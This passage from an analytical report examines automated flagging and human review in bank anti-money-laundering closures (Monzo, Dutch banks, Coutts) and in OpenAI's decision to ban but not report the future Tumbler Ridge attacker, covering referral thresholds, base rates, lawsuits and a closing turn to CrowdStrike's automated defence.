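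| Step | Who or what usually acts | What the plumber notices |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or score | Software, with settings that managers chose | Nothing |
| Alert | Software | Nothing, or one delayed payment |
| Review | Analyst | Perhaps questions about the money |
| Freeze | Software for one payment, staff for an account | He cannot pay anyone |
| Report | Nominated officer | Nothing |
| Closure | Staff or a committee | A letter ending the contract |

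A bank can close an account even if the police take no interest, because it does not need proof of a crime. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) accepts any reasonable concern about financial crime as a proper ground for closure.

The 2002 Act also bans "tipping off". Bank staff commit an offence if they tell the plumber that they have reported him and this is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The purpose is sensible, since a real launderer who was warned would move the money or destroy records. But the plumber could have cleared himself with the undertaker's invoice if anyone had told him which payments looked wrong.

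The ban on telling customers about a report also encourages banks to stay silent when they haven't made one. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers would soon learn that a missing explanation meant a report. Staff are therefore safer sending a standard letter that gives no reason.

### Monzo and the penalty for weak controls

Monzo, an app-based British bank, grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022. In July 2025 the FCA fined it £21,091,300 for weak controls between October 2018 and August 2020, and for then repeatedly breaching a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers. This was the regulator's tenth fine in four years against a bank for failings of this kind.

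The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) traces the problem to Monzo's decision to let customers open accounts with minimal "friction". Monzo did not ask about their occupation or what they wanted the account for. It gave every new personal customer the default rating "No Identified Risk" and relied mainly on transaction monitoring to find criminals later. But a bank can tell whether a payment is unusual only by comparing it with what it expects from that customer, and Monzo had not collected the information it needed to form that expectation.

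Monzo also dropped its address check in early 2019. About 20% of its existing customers had failed the check, and Monzo concluded that failure was not a reliable sign of criminality. However, 47% of the customers it then considered higher risk had failed. The check was therefore informative, but refusing everyone who failed it would have turned away many customers who were presumably harmless. Without the check, people gave their addresses as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office.

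An independent expert, whom Monzo appointed on the FCA's orders, found that the monitoring rules worked as Monzo had intended. The problems arose when analysts investigated the alerts. The software did not record which payment had triggered an alert, so analysts had to find it themselves, and Monzo had given them little guidance on how to investigate. In the first half of 2019, 45% of alerts ended as "undecided", a label for activity that looked odd but did not give the analyst a clear suspicion.

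The expert re-examined 30 cases that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14, including eight that the expert thought staff should have escalated as likely crime. The sample was small and excluded every case that staff had escalated, so it could reveal criminals Monzo had missed but not innocent people it had reported.

False positives made the controls weaker as well as more intrusive. Consultants found in late 2019 that many of Monzo's alerts were false and that nobody had adjusted the system to reduce them. Another check, which searched news reports for customers' names, produced so many false matches that for a time staff read a match only if the customer had also triggered another warning.

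In August 2020 the FCA had Monzo accept a ban on high-risk customers, with 19 detailed criteria defining them. Monzo then opened 26,325 accounts for such customers because of technical flaws and human error. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025) points out that the FCA added £10 million to its penalty calculation to deter such breaches. Monzo's chief executive, TS Anil, told Fortune (2025) that the findings concerned a period that had ended three years earlier, and that the bank had since resolved the problems.

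As part of its repairs, Monzo reviewed 217,000 existing customers with particular risk factors in early 2022 and closed the accounts of 44,163 of them, about one in five. The FCA treats this as evidence that Monzo had known too little about its customers, but does not say how many of the 44,163 had done anything wrong.

All ten fines punished banks for doing too little against crime. A compliance manager can learn from them what missing a launderer may cost, but will find no comparable fine for closing the plumber's account. A bank that sets its threshold to minimise its own costs will therefore set it low.

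### What the closure and complaint figures can show

The figure for 2024/25 is ten times the 45,091 relationships that banks reported ending over financial crime in 2016/17. The FCA counts cases in which financial crime was the "principal driver" of the decision. Its total does not separate criminals from lawful customers or show how often an analyst overruled the software. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told GB News that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation" (*Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*).

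Banks' own records are a weak basis for that assurance. When the FCA asked for the reasons behind closures and refusals, several banks had to change their answers after reviewing the files manually. Staff at many banks had recorded the reason as "other" in large numbers of cases, and some banks had not kept the files.

Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms for free. It received 3,858 complaints about frozen or closed accounts in 2023/24, up from 2,683 the year before (Kubiak, 2024, *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*). Of these, 705 were in the category covering suspected financial crime and politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles and their close associates). Banks ended 408,218 relationships over financial crime in roughly the same period, or about 580 for each complaint in that category.

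That ratio could mean that most closures were justified, since launderers have little reason to complain. It could also mean that innocent customers gave up because their banks had not given a reason they could dispute. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the Ombudsman upheld 36% of complaints in 2023/24, compared with 27% or fewer in each of the three previous years. Banks therefore get a substantial number of cases wrong, but complainants are not a random sample, so nobody can apply the 36% to all 453,230 closures.

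### Dutch checks and the evidence of discrimination

Dutch auditors have looked further into what happens when supervisors push banks to do more. Several banks reached large settlements with prosecutors in 2018 and 2021, and the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), put banks with weak controls through long repair programmes. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that the number of unusual transactions banks reported then rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. Dutch banks have to report at a lower level of concern than banks elsewhere in Europe, but new EU rules will remove this difference in 2027.

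Nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented. Eight banks employed the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff on the work in 2024. The government unit that receives the reports had 64 staff and received more than 8,000 reports a year for each of them. It does not assess the quality of the reports or know which ones it has dealt with.

The court's full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, describes days when a bank sent a burst of reports. At one large bank, the reports in these bursts were markedly worse than usual, mainly because staff had pasted in standard text. The auditors saw signs that the bursts came from deadlines the banks had agreed with DNB. DNB acknowledged that its supervision had helped make banks excessively cautious.

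The auditors also found that 61.8% of 217 bank reports of suspected laundering from 2023 were about a person with a foreign-sounding surname, far higher than the share of people in the Netherlands with a migration background. Names linked to the Middle East and Eastern Europe were especially common.

Software can produce such a pattern without any data on ethnicity or religion. Banks must apply official lists of high-risk countries, and a rule that flags payments to those countries will mostly flag people with relatives there. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks* reports the banks' defence that the European Commission and an intergovernmental task force draw up the lists, and that the checks ignore ethnicity and religion. Rabin Baldewsingh, the national coordinator against discrimination, replied that discrimination does not have to be intentional.

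The lists do not explain everything the auditors heard. Mosques told them that banks asked about the purpose and source of domestic transfers that had no link to cash collections. Catholic and Protestant churches now faced questions mainly when their boards changed. The auditors quote a civil servants' memo about a bank that told a mosque it could not have collected so much money after a prayer. The mosque's board invited the bank to come and watch, but the bank declined. Whatever software had prompted the question, a person refused to believe the mosque's explanation. The mosque could not deposit the cash and kept it on the premises, where it was at risk of theft.

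Meanwhile, 70% of the 149 restaurant, bar and hotel owners the auditors interviewed said their bank had never checked them, although their trade handles a lot of cash and has a higher risk of money laundering. Each group described its own experience, so this is not a measured comparison, but the answers seem inconsistent with the principle that checks should be proportionate to risk.

The auditors call these findings an indication of discrimination, not proof. Victims of labour exploitation, for example, may more often be migrants, which could explain part of the difference. The auditors did not examine the criteria the banks used. Banks investigate a customer before reporting a transaction, so the 61.8% reflects the combined effect of the official lists, the software and the analysts. Nobody outside the banks can say how much each contributed. Dutch law allows a neutral rule that burdens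 one group more than others if the rule serves a legitimate aim. The auditors argue that an effective, risk-based system might justify the difference in treatment, but that nobody has shown this system to be effective.

In research that the Dutch finance ministry published in 2024, one person in ten reported discrimination by a bank, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025). The researchers, whose plan appears in the official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen, studied perceived discrimination and did not try to establish whether a bank had treated anyone unfairly. ING, one of the largest Dutch banks, apologised in May 2025 for how it had questioned customers.

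Banks still have good reason to fear doing too little. In July 2026, DNB fined ABN Amro €8.5 million for failing to investigate suspicious transactions properly (NoticiaCla, *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million over weak anti-money laundering checks*, 2026). Four months earlier, the auditors had criticised excessive checks. According to Dutch News (2026), the large Dutch banks also expect to cut about 2,600 anti-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work. This would leave fewer analysts to review alerts before they affect customers.

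### Nigel Farage and Coutts

Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage in 2023, partly because of his political views, according to City AM's *Surge in ‘debanking’ complaints following Farage-Natwest scandal*. It is the best-known account closure in Britain, and it did not begin with an alert. A committee responsible for the bank's reputation had discussed him. Farage used his legal right to see the data Coutts held on him to obtain the committee's papers, and he made them public.

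Alison Rose, NatWest's chief executive, stepped down in July after admitting to discussing confidential details of the account with the BBC. Peter Flavel, the head of Coutts, left a day later over the handling of the case. Rose lost her post because of that disclosure, so her departure is weak evidence of the penalty for closing an account badly. An independent report found that NatWest had failed to communicate the decision properly, and the BBC reported in March 2025 that the two sides had settled, as MFMac's *Account closure* (2025) recounts.

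Unlike Farage, the plumber would probably have neither a national audience nor a document setting out the bank's reasons. Data protection law lets a bank withhold material if releasing it would hinder the detection of crime, and this exemption may cover the alert and the analyst's notes. Even if he saw them, he might learn only that his payments had matched a rule.

The FCA found no evidence that other customers had lost accounts over their politics, though it admitted that banks' poor records limited this conclusion. It asked senior managers to confirm in writing that their banks had not closed accounts for this reason.

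### Notice, reasons and appeal in the UK since April 2026

The British government changed the rules on account closures after the Farage affair. Banks previously had to give two months' notice. For open-ended contracts made from 28 April 2026, they must give 90 days' notice, explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and tell the customer about any right to complain (Financial Institutions News, *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*). In the House of Lords debate, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, speaking for the opposition, welcomed the duty to give reasons as a way to discourage needless closures (Parallel Parliament, *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

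Someone who opened an account in March 2026 does not benefit from the new rules. The longer notice period also has exceptions and does not unfreeze an account. The FCA expects banks to investigate frozen accounts within "a reasonable timeframe" but sets no fixed limit. Above all, the ban on tipping off still applies. The new rules therefore help most when a bank closes an account for commercial reasons, and least after a financial-crime alert.

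The Ombudsman can partly make up for this. It can accept a bank's evidence in confidence and decide whether the closure was fair without showing the customer everything. The plumber then has someone independent who can question the bank's reasons, but he still cannot correct a mistake in evidence he has never seen.

### Whether reputation should count

Coutts's committee attracted unusual attention, but other banks also refuse or close accounts because of "reputational risk". The FCA read a sample of such files and found a clear rationale in some. In others, the real concern was something else, such as the safety of staff, or was unclear from the file. The regulator could not see why a customer's old, legally spent conviction for a non-violent offence would damage a bank's reputation. Banks invariably lacked clear internal guidance on when reputation should decide a case.

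American regulators have instead dealt with the pressure their own examiners put on banks. Supervisors used to treat reputation as a risk in its own right and could criticise a bank for activities that might harm its public image. Critics had complained since the 2010s that officials used this power to drive lawful but unpopular businesses, such as payday lenders and later cryptocurrency firms, out of the banking system. In March 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for reputation risk. In August President Trump ordered regulators to remove the concept from their guidance.

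The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, made the change binding on 7 April 2026. Their *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), in force since 9 June, bars them from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk, or from pushing it to close accounts because of customers' lawful political or religious views. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

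The OCC and FDIC argue that reputation risk has not helped predict bank failures and has made examinations subjective, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). They add that credit, liquidity and other measurable risks already cover the real threats. Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* notes that the agencies also cite the lack of clear evidence that supervisors have ever prevented losses by protecting banks' reputations.

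Banks depend on depositors' confidence, and the rule still lets examiners act on doubts about a bank's solvency. It covers only harm to public perception that has no clear and direct link to a bank's condition, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). Examiners could therefore still respond to fears like those at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed after depositors worried about its solvency tried to withdraw US$42 billion in one day in March 2023. The rule is harder to defend when a client's conduct disgusts the public and might eventually cause depositors to leave. Supervisors now have to wait for a clearer link to the bank's finances, and by then it may be late to act.

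The rule restrains the agencies but does not settle what banks themselves should be free to do. Banks choose their customers, as other businesses do, and serving a notorious client could lose them trust that is worth money. Criminal courts may also take years to decide serious allegations, and a bank may not want to hold the customer's money in the meantime.

However, most people cannot easily work or rent a home without an account. A customer accused of laundering money can at least produce an invoice, but nobody can disprove a bank's guess about what strangers will think of him. Letting banks act on such guesses also gives power to whoever can organise the loudest complaint. The FCA's files show how easily a bank can use the label "reputational risk" to cover a decision it had no good reason to make.

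A customer's claim to a particular account depends largely on whether they can get one elsewhere. A rich client whom a private bank turns away can find another bank, so his claim is weak. British law requires nine large providers to offer individuals with no other account a basic one without fees or an overdraft, and they may not refuse it on reputational grounds. The FCA found that banks did little to tell people about these accounts, even when closing someone's existing account for reputational reasons.

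Businesses have no such guarantee. Adult entertainment industry representatives told the FCA that people who lost a business account had to work in cash or use a personal account, which revealed their real names to clients and exposed them to blackmail. Some larger charities also struggle to get accounts and fall outside the FCA's consumer protection rules. Consumer groups and other organisations have suggested giving such businesses and charities a legal right to an account, similar to those in France and Belgium, but the FCA regards that as a decision for Parliament.

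## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account: a ban without a report to police

In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, closed a user's account for breaking its rules and decided not to tell the police. Neither Canada nor the United States then had a general duty for chatbot companies to report users they suspected of planning to kill, comparable to the duty of British banks to report customers they suspect of laundering money. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

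The complaint against OpenAI is that it had evidence of a danger to the public and used it only to enforce its own rules. This differs from Robodebt and the bank closures, where organisations hurt people by acting against them on poor evidence.

### From the flag to the second account

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack. OpenAI's software detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

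The user opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned people who return did not detect her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and it then gave the information to the police.

British Columbia's government gives a different account of the decision in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused. No court had tested this allegation when Weichel (2026) reported the filing in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a complaint that refers to two rejected recommendations.

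O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement among staff. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers may have recommended a referral and leaders may have replied that the case fell short of the threshold. If everyone applied the threshold as written, the person who chose it has the most to explain. But if leaders overruled the employees who had read the conversations, they also have to explain why they trusted their own judgment over those employees'.

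### Two decisions about one account

A ban and a referral to police serve different purposes and need different evidence. To ban an account, a reviewer needs to establish that the user broke a rule, which the chats can usually prove. A mistaken ban takes away an innocent person's access to a chatbot, and OpenAI lets people appeal. A referral depends on predicting what the user will do offline. If the prediction is wrong, armed police may go to an innocent person's home, which an appeal can't undo.

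OpenAI could therefore reasonably require more evidence for a referral to police than for a ban. Fraud departments also use two thresholds, but they send cases that fall between them to an analyst who can find out more. OpenAI's reviewers had already looked at this account, and after the ban the company did nothing further about the danger the account holder might pose. It could, for example, have asked an outside specialist in violent behaviour for a second opinion, or watched more closely for her return.

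The ban did little for public safety, although a manager who judged safety work by the number of banned accounts would have counted it as a success. It ended one account's access to ChatGPT, but the user could still open another. It also meant that OpenAI could learn nothing more from the first account about whether the danger was growing.

Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to a teenager's. It may notify parents who have done so in rare cases of acute distress, but it does not notify parents who haven't linked accounts.

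### The meaning of "credible and imminent planning"

Each word in the threshold excluded some dangerous people. "Planning" suggests that the user has discussed a target, a method or a time, which a dangerous user may never do in a chat. "Credible" requires a reviewer to judge whether a stranger means what she types. "Imminent" is the hardest to defend in this case. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew its date might have concluded in June 2025 that it was not imminent.

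Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, because officers who must act within the hour cannot check the facts first, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to tell the police at all. With several months, the police could have made ordinary inquiries, such as checking their own records or speaking to the family.

American law may have influenced the wording. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but it lets them tell the authorities when an emergency threatens death or serious injury and disclosure cannot wait. OpenAI later relied on the Act in court when it tried to keep the attacker's chats secret. The judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).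 If the Act does not apply, it is no reason for OpenAI to wait until a danger is imminent.

By February 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its criteria, so that a case could qualify for referral even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The evidence was therefore enough for a referral under one reasonable set of criteria but not under another, and the result depended on which criteria people at OpenAI had chosen. However, this is easier to concede after an attack, when everyone knows which account mattered.

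O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which would mean it began before the attack. She does not say in her letter whether anyone then rechecked the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a check might have brought the Tumbler Ridge account to the police's attention in time. When an organisation lowers a threshold because it was missing real dangers, the cases it recently dismissed are an obvious place to look for them.

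### Why most flags are false

OpenAI could not simply send every flag to the police. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its detector finds 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The detector flags 900 dangerous users and 999,999 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged user is dangerous is

900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%

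or about 1 in 1,100. The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless people, but there are almost a million of them for each dangerous one. This starting proportion is called the base rate, and it limits what any detector can achieve. A perfect ability to find dangerous users would add only 100 real cases to the million flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, although only about 1 in 112 flags would then be real.

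Human review can greatly improve these odds. If each flag takes ten minutes to read, a million flags take about 167,000 hours, or the work of roughly 100 full-time reviewers for a year. A large company can afford that. Suppose the reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones to a second group, which reviews those cases with the same accuracy.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
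|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | 900 | 999,999 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After the first review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| After the second review | 729 | about 100 | about 7 in 8 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two groups make unrelated mistakes, although both read the same chats. If a crime novelist's notes look dangerous to the first reviewer, they will probably look dangerous to the second. If the second group repeats half of the first group's mistakes about harmless users, about 5,000 harmless users remain, and only about one referral in eight concerns a dangerous person. In either case the process misses 271 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

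### What reviewers can and cannot know

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company asks its reviewers to read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, or ban the user. People can do this work well. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may see that a threat comes from a character in a screenplay, or that someone is describing violence they suffered.

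Reviewers cannot learn facts that are missing from the chats by reading them more closely. These may include whether the user has access to a gun, has frightened a teacher or is already known to the police. Relatives, schools and officers may each know one of these facts, and a referral is partly a way to bring them together. A company that waits until the chats alone prove the danger will therefore wait too long in some cases.

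Reviewers also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. As with a blocked payment, nobody sees what a referred user would have done otherwise. Reviewers learn little from dismissed cases either, because only an attack provides a clear result, and attacks are rare. They may trust flags too readily because of automation bias, or too little after many false alarms.

### The case against a lower threshold

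The cost-minimising rule from the fraud example gives alarming results when the missed risk is a murder. If a missed attack counts as 1,000 times worse than a needless police visit, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, and the average flag in the example falls just short of it. If the ratio is 1,200, the threshold drops to about 0.08%, and following the rule would mean sending the police all one million names.

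No police force could use such a list. The visits would take officers away from other emergencies, and the 900 dangerous people would be no easier to find. The flood of reports from Dutch banks was a milder version of this problem. The rule also assumes that a referral always prevents the attack. If referrals work half the time, the probability of danger must be about twice as high for a referral to be worthwhile.

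Needless contact with the police can do serious harm. In 2020 an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore after a former boyfriend asked the police to check that she was safe. People in a mental-health crisis are especially vulnerable to such harm, and they are more likely to write things that alarm a reviewer. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they do not want to act on. If they describe those thoughts to a chatbot, a detector may flag the description as a threat.

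Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, and ChatGPT sometimes persuades them to look for help. If users expect that OpenAI will report a frightening message to the police, some will stop asking for help. Dangerous users will also learn to say less, which would make them harder to detect. OpenAI operates in many countries, and in some of them the police may be a danger to the person it reports.

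These arguments are very strong against referring people to police because software flagged them, but weaker against referring someone whose chats trained staff have read and judged serious enough for a ban. By then the odds are much better than 1 in 1,100, though nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much better without knowing how many users it bans for violence. Police forces could look into all of them if there are a few hundred a year, but not if there are several hundred thousand. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing the figure.

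### What OpenAI promised and what it has shown

O'Leary's letter made several commitments to the Canadian government. Later documents give some evidence about whether OpenAI kept them.

| Commitment in February 2026 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep improving the referral criteria, with help from experts | OpenAI's April post describes flexible criteria and expert help with difficult cases |
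| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | OpenAI did not mention them in the April post |
| Direct distressed users to local support | The April post describes local crisis resources |
| Catch banned users who return | The April post describes attempts to detect and block new accounts, without results |
| Review the detection thresholds periodically | The April post describes continuing work on detection, without results |
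| Work on transparency about referrals | OpenAI has published one quarterly total and promised a report in early 2027 |

Most of this evidence is OpenAI's own description of its procedures. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that the company never delivered the reforms it promised. The published documents show that OpenAI changed its stated criteria, but they do not show how its staff apply them, so they cannot settle the dispute.

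The revised wording is broader in that the April post refers to an imminent and credible "risk" of harm to others, whereas the June 2025 threshold required "planning". But the risk must still be imminent, so a reviewer could again hesitate over someone who seems likely to attack in several months. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account suggests that staff interpret "imminent" loosely.

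On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the number reveals little because OpenAI did not give an earlier total for comparison, the countries involved or the number of cases that led to an arrest. OpenAI makes referrals regularly, at a rate of about 800 a year, but the total does not show whether it used good judgement in making them.

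OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the lawyer is right, it led to an innocent man being jailed.

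OpenAI publishes fuller numbers where the law requires it to report. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. These came from officials who already had a concern, whereas in June 2025 only OpenAI knew about the account.

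The October announcement also introduced actions between doing nothing and calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These are automated mitigations too, and they will sometimes cut off a novelist or a frightened person looking for help. Such mistakes are far easier to correct than a mistaken police visit. But a pause, like the ban, does nothing about a danger outside the chatbot unless it also prompts someone to look into the case.

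OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country, and it will choose which findings are "meaningful" enough to share.

### The lawsuits

The victims and their families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, where the company has its headquarters. In early September 2026 another 30 people, including witnesses to the attack, joined them (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026)), bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new claims, saying it had abandoned mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI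 for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own lawsuit on 21 September and said any proceeds would support the town, including construction of a new school.

OpenAI first disputed where the cases should be heard. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss them in September. OpenAI argued that the claims belong in a British Columbia court because most of the witnesses and records are there and the case involves the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun regulation. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the user. Both arguments have some force, since the evidence about the attack is mainly in Canada and the evidence about the decision is mainly in California.

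On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. OpenAI compared its situation with the best-known exception, which dates from 1976, when the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

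OpenAI argues that it is not in the position of a therapist, who has clinical training and knows the patient, because it runs software that hundreds of millions of people use. This argument is weaker once OpenAI's staff have read a particular user's conversations to assess the danger. British Columbia argues that by staying silent at that point, OpenAI "assumed the risk" of whatever followed. American courts can hold someone liable for carrying out a protective task carelessly, but usually only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. The families may find either hard to prove, since nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was watching the account.

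A ruling for either side could have unwelcome effects. If reviewing an account makes a company liable, its lawyers may advise it to review fewer accounts. If the company owes no duty even after a review, it can collect evidence of danger and ignore it without being liable. Banks cannot avoid liability by not monitoring their customers, because the law requires them to monitor as well as to report suspicions.

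The claimants would also have to prove that a referral would have made a difference. British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the police would have had to take the report seriously in June 2025, find lawful grounds to act, and take action that was still having an effect in February.

OpenAI also defended ChatGPT, telling the court that the chatbot had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Based on these figures, its safeguards seem to have often worked as intended, but the software also appears to have had many chances to alert a person. The court may therefore want to know whether any of the refusals occurred on the second account and whether anyone at OpenAI looked at them.

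### Access to the evidence

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's chat records before it sued, and the company refused. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, published parts of the conversations in the autumn. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported the federal government's reaction to the first article.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations under seal. She ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow exceptions, mainly for material about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that British Columbia opposed it. Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the records in the month or more that the request was pending.

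Privacy was a serious reason for caution in June 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to report a living user who had committed no known crime. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the records now that she is dead and her victims want to know what the company saw. The conversations will let outsiders judge whether the evidence met the threshold, but the claimants will need OpenAI's internal messages and staff testimony to learn what its reviewers recommended and who made the final decision.

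### What a Canadian reporting law would have to settle

Canada had no AI statute when OpenAI reviewed the account. Two federal bills, one on artificial intelligence and one on online harms, had lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session. The commitments in O'Leary's letter are voluntary, and breaking them carries no penalty of its own.

A legal duty to report could set the threshold for reporting instead of leaving it to the company. Legislators would have to decide how serious and how likely the danger must be, and which authority should receive the report. A specialist unit might be better than a local police station, because its staff could compare reports from several companies and involve mental-health services where a police visit would make things worse. The law would also need to protect employees who report in good faith, even if their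 managers disagree.

A Canadian law that punished AI companies only for missing threats would encourage them to report too much, as the Dutch banks did. Legislators could make excessive reporting visible too by requiring the companies to publish how many people they ban, how many they refer to the police, and how many of those referrals the police found useful.

### Who has answered so far

OpenAI's representatives met four Canadian ministers and a parliamentary secretary on 24 February 2026, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. The ministers could question the company and press it for changes, but they could not impose a penalty at the meeting. In the spring Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, but he did not have to answer questions about how the company reached that decision.

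By early December, no court had ordered OpenAI or Altman to pay anything, and the company had not publicly named the person who made the June 2025 decision. The reviewers have not become a moral crumple zone, since British Columbia alleges that they gave the right advice and blames the managers above them.

The Robodebt inquiries could compel officials to testify even after the government had settled with the victims. The Tumbler Ridge families, by contrast, depend mainly on their lawsuits to obtain testimony from OpenAI. If the court dismisses their claims, OpenAI might not compensate them or explain its decision. A settlement could compensate them but end the case before anyone from the company has to testify about who decided not to call the police.

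## Automatic defence and repair of computer systems: CrowdStrike and Amazon

OpenAI's staff had time to read a user's conversations before deciding what to do about them. Teams that defend computer networks or keep online services running may have only minutes. Suppose a malicious program infects one machine on a company's network, and the number of infected machines then doubles every two minutes. By the time an analyst has spent 20 minutes studying the first alert, 1,024 machines will be infected. Faults can spread quickly too, because when one server fails, its work passes to the others, which may then fail under the extra load.

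There are also too many events for people to review individually. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tells investors that its systems process trillions of events a week. If one event in a million needed five minutes of an analyst's time, every trillion events a week would require about 2,100 full-time analysts.

Security and operations teams let software block programs, isolate machines and restart services without human approval for each action. People decide beforehand how to test the software, what it has permission to change, and how many machines a single action can affect. A mistake in one of these decisions can go unnoticed for months and then affect every machine at once.

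### The rule that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's machines. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can stop malicious software before the software writes files to the disk. But a failure in the kernel can bring down the whole machine, whereas Windows closes an ordinary program that fails.

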